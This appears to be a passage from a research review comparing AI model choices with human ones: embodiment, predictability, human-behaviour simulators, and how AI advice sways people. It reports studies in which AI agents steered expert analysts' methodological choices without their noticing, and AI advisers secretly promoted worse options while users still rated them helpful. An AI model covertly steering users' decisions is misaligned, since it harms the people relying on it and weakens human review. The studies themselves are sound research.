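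The wording of the task may also have mattered. The form called for a goal and a scoring system for each activity. Because resting is hard to score, an assistant could easily read the form as a request for inventive games. People received the same form and still suggested resting, so the wording can explain the gap only if GPT-4o interpreted it differently.

People also tend to write about unusual events more than routine ones. Learning from text could therefore lead a model to underestimate how often people spend a quiet hour on the sofa.

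### Experiments that could separate the causes

The simplest experiment would change only the prompt. Researchers could tell a model that it has been on its feet for 12 hours and then give it the list of objects. If it now suggests lying down, it can connect tiredness with rest but had no tiredness to respond to in the original task. If it still proposes a music contest, either it doesn't make that connection or its training leads it to give entertaining answers regardless. A second prompt could ask what most people would really do in the room, which would show whether the model had interpreted the original task as a request for clever ideas.

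**Testing one model before and after post-training** would keep the lack of a body constant. Cheung and colleagues did this with their moral dilemmas. For the room task, a base model could read a file of participants' answers and write the next one. If it suggested rest and housework about as often as people did, while the post-trained version hardly ever did, post-training would be responsible for nearly all of the gap. If both versions rarely suggested rest, that would give some support to the embodiment view, although the cause could also be that written text rarely mentions naps.

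**Comparing text-only models with models trained on images** tests the effect of sensory input. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues that if systems with and without sensory grounding show no measurable difference on a task, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for that task.

Qihui Xu and colleagues tested whether images help by checking if models trained on them improved most on features related to sight. In people's ratings, how easily they can picture a thing is closely related to how much they experience it by sight (a correlation of 0.69), while taste is almost unrelated to sight (0.01). How strongly a feature was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvements over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvements over PaLM.

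This pattern suggests that images helped, but the researchers acknowledge they couldn't isolate the effect. Companies disclose little about how they train their models, and training on images isn't the only difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also had plenty of room to improve on the features most related to sight. In the 2023 version of the study, its correlation with people was only 0.27 for sight and 0.26 for how easy a word is to picture.

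A cleaner test would be to train two models of the same size on the same text, with the same post-training, and give only one of them images. Researchers could then compare the models' choices as well as their ratings. Images may have only a limited effect on choices, since GPT-5.4 worked from the screen in the potion game and still pursued very few goals.

**Giving an agent needs** would test the part of embodiment that images and robot limbs leave out. Three copies of an agent could learn in a simulated house. The first would only watch recordings, the second would move around freely, and the third would also have an energy level that falls as it acts and permanently ends its run at zero. All three would then receive the list of objects with no energy rule in force. The rule has to be removed because it rewards resting when energy is low, so resting under it would prove little. If only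 the third copy suggested rest more often than the first, needs would have affected its choices beyond the setting in which it learned them. If the second copy did so too, controlling a body would be enough to produce the effect.

Beaulieu and Kriegman might object that an energy level set by a programmer is no more a real need than a phone's battery warning. By that reasoning, a failed experiment wouldn't be evidence that needs are unimportant. But a successful one would still show that an artificial substitute for a need can change what an agent chooses.

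**People with different bodily experience** offer a way to test this explanation without AI. Qihui Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind or with limited vision understood colour concepts much as sighted people do. Language can apparently make up for a lot of missing sensory experience. But blind people have other senses, move around and get hungry, so these studies don't show that language could replace all bodily experience at once. The studies also cover only concepts, and people who agree on what "red" means may still want different things.

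For choices, researchers could give the room task to people with paralysis, or to patients like Damasio's, who have senses and needs but lack the usual feelings about their options. They could also test the same people twice, once after a good night's sleep and once after a night shift. Lu and colleagues recorded participants' mood and how alert or calm they felt that day, but only as controls in their analysis. If people suggest much more rest when they are tired, bodily states affect even imagined choices, and a model's lack of them becomes a plausible cause of the gap. If their suggestions barely change, fatigue probably doesn't explain why people thought of the sofa and GPT-4o didn't.

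## Are model choices harder to predict than human ones?

People who let a model act for them want to know what it will do. They can predict its next choice from its past choices, from other models' choices, or from what they think a person would do. A model can be easy to predict in one of these ways and hard in another.

Suppose a household asks an AI assistant every Saturday how to spend a free hour, and it suggests sorting the spice rack 95 times out of 100. Of a hundred people with the same free hour, 50 would watch a film, 30 would go for a walk, 18 would take a nap and 2 would sort the spices. Someone who knows the assistant's record can guess "spice rack" and be right 95% of the time. Someone who imagines what a person would do will guess "film", which is right half the time for a randomly chosen person but at most 5% of the time for the assistant. The assistant is therefore easier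 to predict than a stranger for someone who knows its record, but much harder for someone who relies on analogy with people. Its record doesn't help to predict another company's assistant, which might nearly always suggest a crossword.

Past behavior helps predict people's choices too. A woman's partner may know that she always takes a walk on Saturdays, and may predict her choices as well as anyone can predict the model's. A fair comparison gives the forecaster the same amount of information about the person and the model.

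### Repeated choices and small changes

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared models with people on two classic economics tasks. One was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, but people often bid more.

In the other task, a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. Suppose a newspaper costs the seller $3 and sells for $12, unsold copies are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. An extra copy is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is at least 3/12, or 25%, so the seller should order about 75. People tend to order closer to the average demand of 50.

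Instructions about risk changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways but didn't produce the variety that people show. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of the study for businesses, adds that models were much more consistent than people when the scenario stayed the same but often reacted more sharply to slight changes in it. The summary gives no figures for either effect.

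A model can be more consistent than a person and still be harder to predict. For example, a model might approve every loan applicant with a credit score of 700 or more and reject everyone else. It would always give the same applicant the same answer, but a bank that had seen its decisions only at scores of 680 and 720 couldn't tell what it would do at 705. A human loan officer who becomes gradually more willing to lend as scores rise may be less consistent, but her approval rate at 705 will lie between her rates at 680 and 720.

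The bank could find the model's threshold with a few more tests. Testing the effect of wording is harder, because a request can be reworded in so many ways. A long record of a model's choices is therefore most useful when the new case closely resembles the old ones, as in the potion game, where Molinaro and colleagues found little variation between runs of the same model.

### Do different models give the same answers?

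Models seem more alike when they write than when they choose potions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. They measured how similar two answers were by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.

Each model answered each request 50 times, and in 79% of cases those 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on which models were compared. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and success, two Alibaba models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

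These scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but describe it only as a reference for the scale. Two advertisements for the same phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem, even if both are original.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Their median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains when the ideas differ. Neither team collected people's answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether those answers would have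 been more varied.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them, with no second group of similar size. A sculptor came next at 18.4%, and a weaver appeared in 13.6%. These shares overlap because some answers included several metaphors. Of the 617 answers with only one, 85.1% used the river.

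Someone who guesses "river" will therefore usually be right, even without knowing which model wrote the answer. Answers to most other requests are probably harder to predict, because answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Similar wording also doesn't guarantee the same decision. Two replies to "Should I take the job in Leeds?" could share nearly every sentence about salary, rent and friends but recommend opposite things. A measure of overall similarity might rate them as nearly identical, even though they differ on what matters most to the person asking. These studies show that one model's writing can help predict another's, but they don't show this for choices.

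### How people generalise from a model's answers

Most users form expectations of a model after seeing it do a few things, without a long record of its choices or the answers of 15 others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, using models that are now several generations old.

In one study, people estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a wrong answer tended to have more effect than a right one, particularly when the wrong answer was to a question people considered easy.

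Someone who can do difficult mathematics can usually add, so it is sensible to expect a person who succeeds at a hard task to manage an easier one. Llama 2 70B, however, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then got a simple sum wrong.

A more capable model can do worse in use when people infer its other abilities from one they have seen. Suppose one model can only answer arithmetic questions. Its user realises this, asks it 100 of them, and gets 100 right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem and trusts it with 100 questions of each of the three types. It gets only 200 of the 300 right.

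To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict how people's expectations would change, then compared the predicted expectations with the answers of eight models. If a user relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.57 out of 1. If the user demanded 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, but the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so this is weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more.

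The study also concerns capability, meaning whether models get answers right. A person could know exactly which sums a model can do and still not know how it would divide money with a stranger.

### Forecasting a model and forecasting other people

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to forecast choices that have no single correct answer. In January 2025, 300 Americans made decisions such as how many tokens to bet on a gamble and how many to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice an AI chatbot would make for a busy user facing the same problems. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants weren't told this. They saw the instructions it had received and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the correct figure.

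In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants' predictions also leaned towards their own choices, so those who gave more to strangers expected the chatbot to give more. People who used AI more often didn't make better predictions.

He and colleagues describe the two errors with one formula:

forecast = ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·m + r·b

Here a is what the forecaster would choose, m is the average human choice, and b is how far the model's choice lies from that average. Both ρ and r range from 0 to 1, and a perfect forecaster has ρ = 0 and r = 1. A higher ρ means that forecasters lean more on their own choice when predicting the model's, and a lower r means that they miss more of the difference between the model's choice and the human average.

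Suppose people give away 30 tokens on average and the model gives 50, so the difference, b, is 20. With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.25, someone who would give 10 tokens predicts that the model will give 27 (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.25 × 20). Someone who would give 60 predicts 47. The average prediction across all forecasters is 35, which is 15 below the model's 50.

In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's average choices instead of the chatbot's. Their predictions leaned towards their own choices about as much as the first group's had, but were substantially more accurate. This is the most direct evidence that people find a model harder to predict than other people. Expecting choices near the human average works much better for predicting people than for predicting a model that chooses differently.

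These errors can harm people when they decide whether to delegate a choice. Suppose an AI system's choices miss what the user wants by 30 points. The user notices only half of the gap and expects a miss of 15. A simple default choice would miss by 12, so the user sensibly keeps the decision. The developer then improves the system until it misses by 20. The user now expects a miss of 10, hands over the decision and ends up worse off than before. He et al. prove that a real improvement in a system can harm its users in this way.

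The experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and had it choose without writing out any reasoning. Newer models may make choices that are easier to predict. The participants also never saw any of GPT-4o's past choices, so the result shows how well people predict a model by analogy. We don't know how quickly they would improve with feedback.

People sometimes expect models to behave differently from people. In a "beauty contest" game, each player picks a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If all the players reason this through and expect the others to do the same, they all choose 0. According to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people chose 0 more often against language models than against other people. Of the 11 who chose 0 against models, six mentioned the models'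 ability to reason, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

Eleven explanations are too few to show how common each belief is, but they suggest that some people compare models to a perfectly logical machine instead of to a person, which can be just as misleading. In the fishing game described earlier, for example, GPT-5 stuck with a half-full net for longer than people did, although switching would have been better.

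### Longer tasks and inconsistent errors

Economic choices take a model one short answer, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors that models make on longer tasks are consistent or erratic. They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer the question four times:

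| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The model that always answers 13 is wrong but perfectly predictable. The model that switches between 7 and 13 has the same error, but you can't tell from its past answers which it will give next. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence".

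Researchers measured the share of errors that were inconsistent across repeated attempts at the same task. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also need more reasoning, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had more inconsistent errors than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

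As Qwen3 models got larger, they made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The share of error that comes from variance can rise without a model becoming less predictable. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a new one has a squared bias of 1 and the same variance. The share rises from 20% to 67%, but both models' answers are equally scattered.

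Most of these tasks had a right answer, which is needed to calculate bias. The closest the study came to an open-ended decision was a set of safety questions that models answered in their own words. For these, the researchers measured only how much the answers varied, and found more variation on questions that led to longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

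Although models repeat their decisions more consistently than people, small chances of variation add up over a long task. If an agent takes its usual step 98% of the time, it will follow its usual route in 67% of 20-step runs and fewer than 2% of 200-step runs. Different routes can still lead to the same result, and an agent may notice and correct a wrong turn. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variation accumulates unless something corrects it, but they didn't test the cause.

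Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. If the third model in the table averaged four independent answers each time, its variance would fall from 4 to 1, while its bias would stay the same. Hägele and colleagues saw this pattern when they combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to exam questions. Averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as sending an email.

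No people attempted the same tasks. In a separate survey, one group of people ranked various humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey recorded people's impressions, so it can't show whether a person's errors over a long project would be more consistent than a model's.

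### Measuring tendencies directly

A researcher can measure a model's tendencies and use them to forecast what it will do on new tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this with their formula, which gives each question an "ideal band" for a tendency such as caution. Suppose a model correctly answers a question that requires caution between −2 and +1, but fails an equally easy one that requires caution between 0 and +3. Its caution probably lies between −2 and 0. About 250 questions narrow the estimate much further.

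Without special instructions, the models differed widely. On a scale where −3 is reckless and +3 is extremely cautious, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, GPT-4o scored −1.34 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.10. Prompts that told models to be more or less cautious usually moved these scores in the intended direction, so a forecast needs to account for the prompt as well as the model.

The researchers then trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. They scored it by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. On a set of questions where some had no answer in the accompanying text, the program averaged 0.673 for models with a neutral prompt when it used information about the capabilities each question required. Adding information about tendencies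 raised this to 0.693.

On six existing tests, the extra information made almost no difference when the program had trained on other questions from the same tests. When the whole test was new, the extra information helped for 10 of the 12 models and raised the score by 0.019 on average, which means about two more pairs in every hundred were put in the right order. The gain is small, but forecasters need the most help with tasks that have no record.

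In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released questions for 28 tendencies, including altruism, competitiveness and the need for power. GPT-4o wrote each question to have a particular ideal band, or range of levels, and GPT-5.1 judged the ideal band without seeing the intended one. The judged and intended bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This comparison tests the quality of the questions, not any model's tendencies.

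The list comes largely from human psychology, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that some of its distinctions may not apply to AI. Their questions also have a correct option. To forecast open-ended decisions from the answers, researchers would have to show that a model's caution on these questions predicts, for example, whether it asks before emailing a file.

### Would a body make models more predictable?

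Something without a body can still be predictable. A vending machine, for example, has no needs or feelings, and its behaviour is easy to predict. Hunger, tiredness and mood may partly explain why the same person decides differently on different days, in which case a model without them should be more consistent. The variation on long tasks could also have a cause unrelated to lacking a body, since models choose their words partly at random and small differences can build up.

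The embodiment view is more plausible when people forecast by analogy with themselves. People can use their own reactions to predict someone who also gets tired and fears losing money, but those reactions may mislead them about a model. The results from He and colleagues fit this account. However, the decision problems in their study mostly involved dividing or betting small sums, where bodily needs matter little. Differences due to post-training would also have misled the forecasters just as much.

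A better test would ask people to predict the choices of several models and of other people, both in decisions that depend on rest or physical danger and in decisions that don't. If forecasters are misled because models lack bodily needs, their extra errors about models should occur mostly in the first kind of decision. Half of the forecasters could also see 20 of each model's earlier choices. If this removed most of their errors, it would suggest that the models were predictable and that forecasters had erred only by assuming that models choose as people do.

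The evidence so far supports the claim that models are harder to predict by analogy with ourselves, at least for GPT-4o in these economic problems. It doesn't support the broader claim that models are less predictable than people. A model's past behaviour is often a very good guide to its choices on short, familiar tasks. It is less useful on long tasks, but nobody has yet measured whether a person's past behaviour would be a better guide there.

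## Can training, prompting or human review bring decisions closer to human judgement?

Developers can try to bring a model's decisions closer to people's by training it on human choices, describing a person in its prompt, or having someone check its work. Whether a closer match is an improvement depends on the model's job.

### Whose choices should a model copy?

Suppose a bus company plans a discount with confusing rules, and 30% of passengers will misread them and overpay. A researcher who tests the plan on simulated passengers needs about 30% of them to misread the rules too, but an assistant that buys a ticket for a real passenger should get the discount.

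A simulated research subject is meant to predict people, so it should reproduce their errors. But recorded choices aren't always the ones a researcher wants to predict. Suppose 80% of attentive participants prefer option A to option B, but a tenth of the sample is bored and clicks at random. Then 77% of the sample will choose A (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50), and a simulator that fits the data perfectly will reproduce the effect of the random clicks. Real passengers may also work out the discount after a month, which a simulator trained on first reactions would miss.

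An assistant that copies its user's decisions can also be useful. The user can predict what it will do, and people's choices reflect knowledge they would struggle to write down, such as which two cousins shouldn't sit together at a wedding. But people want help partly to avoid their own mistakes. Someone who always arrives late at the airport would want an assistant to book an earlier taxi than they would choose themselves.

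A model that copies the goals of people in general can do worse than one that copies the user's goals. Molinaro and colleagues mention Tessa, a wellness chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended after it began suggesting weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Weight loss is a common goal, so a model that matched the public's mix of goals would suggest it often.

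A better standard for an assistant is what the user would want after enough thought and with the relevant facts, but nobody can observe that directly. An assistant that refuses to order cigarettes because the user would "really" prefer to quit may only be following its developer's opinion. Asking users afterwards whether they approve can help check this, but not if the assistant's own arguments persuaded them.

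### Centaur and its critics

Centaur, one of the models in the potion game, is the best-known attempt to train a model to choose as people do. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text and trained Llama to predict what the person chose next. They penalised poor predictions as in ordinary text training, but only on the words that recorded a choice.

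The researchers left Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small addition to them, using a method called QLoRA. For a square table of parameters W, the method learns two thin tables, B and A, and uses:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.2% as many. Training therefore takes far fewer computing resources and preserves most of what the model had already learned.

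Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training. It predicted these people's choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments. It also predicted choices well in some modified experiments, including ones with new cover stories or altered rules.

Critics accept much of this but dispute what it means. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating matching behaviour as a sign that the model works like the human mind, and argues that researchers should examine the training data before interpreting the scores. The main test used new participants in experiments that Centaur had already seen in training. If 60% of earlier participants picked the left-hand option, a program can predict the next group's choices fairly well from that figure alone.

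Predicting one choice is also easier than playing a whole game. Suppose a person repeats their last choice 90% of the time and switches when they get bored. A program that always gives "same as last time" a probability of 0.9 will score well if it can see the person's real record. When it plays by itself, it will switch at random moments rather than when a person would get bored. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that the behaviour Centaur generates by itself differs systematically from people's, even though its predictions are accurate. This fits Centaur's results in the potion game, where most of its variety came from random sampling.

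Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) gave Centaur misleading instructions, such as to answer with the same letter every time. In some tasks, it still predicted the original participants' choices well, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the data and made little use of the instructions. This may not matter for predicting how people will behave in a familiar experiment, but it matters a lot when a request is unclear, because the wording is most of the information the model has.

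Centaur's training data may also have included few examples of people choosing goals. Molinaro and colleagues point out that nearly all psychology experiments give participants a goal and then measure how they pursue it.

### Training a model to stand in for a user

Other developers train models to play a particular person, such as someone commenting on a news story. The simplest method, imitation, rewards a model for predicting the person's exact words. If a commenter wrote "Typical, fares will be up again by spring", a model that predicted "Typical, fares will be down again by spring" would have only one word wrong but would express the opposite opinion.

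*HumanLM* (2026) instead trains a model to match six things behind a reply: the writer's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating. The researchers compared this with other training methods on several sets of real responses. The average scores on news comments, where higher is better, were:

| Model | Average match |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without extra training | 8.9 |
| Trained to imitate replies | 6.2 |
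| Trained by reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 11.3 |
| HumanLM | 12.7 |

Training the model by imitation made it perform worse than no extra training. HumanLM's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning was modest, and the two scored the same on values. HumanLM also trains for the qualities that the test scores, which should give it an advantage. Its average ranged from 10.8 on chat messages to 35.5 on opinions, so a good result on one kind of writing is weak evidence about another. The test also scores what people write, not what they do. Someone who writes an angry comment about bus fares may still buy a season ticket, and the test wouldn't show whether the simulator would make the same choice.

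A developer could also reward a simulator whenever a judge can't tell its reply from a person's. But a simulator that always gives the majority's answer in a natural tone could pass every time. The judge would have to compare batches of replies to notice that the minority's answers were missing.

Describing a person in the prompt takes far less effort than any of this training, but it made little difference in the potion game, the room task or the wargame with simulated teams. A label such as "student" or "pacifist" doesn't specify how such a person would weigh a particular choice, and it leaves out temporary states such as boredom. Models also have tendencies from post-training, such as finishing the job and giving a definite answer, that work against the label.

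### Experts who followed a coin flip

If a model can't be relied on to decide as a person would, a company can let it do the work and leave the decisions to a person. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial of this arrangement with its coding agent, Claude Code. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 analysts who specialise in working out causes from data. Each spent about an hour using the agent to estimate whether an advice programme had raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended either extending the programme to all farms or ending it.

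On the way, the analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions") reports how often analysts chose the one their agent favoured:

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
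| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By their change over time, or by their levels after adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the programme, or all members | 81% |

The choice of how to weight farms can reverse a conclusion. Suppose one farm grows 900 tonnes and gains 1% from the programme, while another grows 100 tonnes and gains 9%. The average gain is 5% if the farms count equally and 1.8% if they are weighted by production. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, so the first average would support extending the programme and the second would support ending it.

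For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting data, and to concede if the data clearly contradicted it. The trial then compared analysts whose agents favoured one option with those whose agents favoured the other.

A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Switching the agent's preference to the other option changed the probability of analysts choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, then in 72% of decisions the analyst would have chosen differently had the agent favoured the other option.

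The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it didn't. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was statistically significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main one (p = 0.069). However, in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the choice of method, even if the person resists its opinion on the conclusion.

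Analysts who had already taken a side before the agent argued for one switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* ("AI agents can influence experts' judgement"). These figures probably rest on fewer than 50 of the 200 decisions, because the agent gave its view first in 77% of them. Experience, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the effect, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) ("AI quietly leads experts astray"). However, a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

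Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

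### How much the trial can show

The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third of them had two years or less of experience in analysis. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) ("Experts follow the agent without noticing") adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

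The researchers also told the agent to take sides, which may have made it more influential than an ordinary one. But in a separate check, an agent with no assigned side still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts followed an ordinary agent's leanings as closely as they followed the agent in the trial, and each decision was independent, about 55% of them would make the same four choices about method (0.86⁴). If they tossed a coin for each choice, only about 6% would make any given set of four. Teams that had all followed the same model could then appear to confirm one another's findings.

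No analyst worked with a human colleague who argued for one side, so the trial doesn't show that people defer to an AI agent more than to a person. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal that people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, estate agents valued homes after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The prices affected the estate agents as much as students, but the estate agents largely denied being influenced.

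Anthropic sells the agent it studied. Two authors work for the company, and the third was in its fellowship programme. The main result isn't favourable to the product, but another one is. Six of the 11 analysts who worked without AI made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. The 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the agent may not be the reason for these differences.

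*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's earlier study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people usually make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. In the trial, decisions about how to measure and compare farms largely determined the recommendation. People who control the overall plan may therefore have less control over the result than they appear to.

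People can fail to notice advice that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers secretly promoted a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five to eight times. For purchases, 79% to 87% of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant serves its user's considered wishes.

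### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who reviews a model's answer can also decide that nobody knows enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes this less likely. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

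In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, but 6% and 3% when they could consult it. The other three experiments also tested whether money made a difference, using versions in which people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
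|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the payments | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Financial incentives led people to request the AI's advice less often and made them more accurate when they had access to it. They also declined to answer slightly more often, but still far less often than people without AI. Declining would have paid better, since answering was worthwhile only with more than a 50% chance of being right. At the rates in the experiment with reminders, a person with AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions, and a person without it about 3 cents.

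AI also made people much more confident. When no money was at stake, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it. When money was at stake, it was 38 without AI and 74 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot usually gets simple facts right has some reason to trust it about a film. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly, so the same trust in a newer model might have led to correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually right.

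When no money was at stake, people with AI got about a third as many answers right as the group without it. If they had used AI only for questions they couldn't answer, the two groups would have got the same number right. Some must therefore have accepted the model's wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly themselves.

### What a person's final say guarantees

Requiring a person to make the final decision still establishes who is responsible and lets that person stop a plainly wrong action. But the requirement is much weaker evidence that the person judged independently. In the analysts' trial, both options were defensible, so a reviewer looking only for mistakes would have had no reason to reject either. The reviewer would have needed to ask whether the analyst had considered the other option.

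Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first, or give the best argument for each option. Analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions, so either change could affect many decisions. But the trial didn't test these remedies, and a person with no view of the subject may have little to write when the agent asks.

An organisation could measure how independent its reviewers are by randomly splitting them into two groups and giving both the same cases, with the agent favouring one option for the first group and the other option for the second. Suppose 80% approve a grant when the agent favours it and 30% do when it doesn't. The agent's preference then changes the outcome in about half of the cases, even though a person signs every decision.
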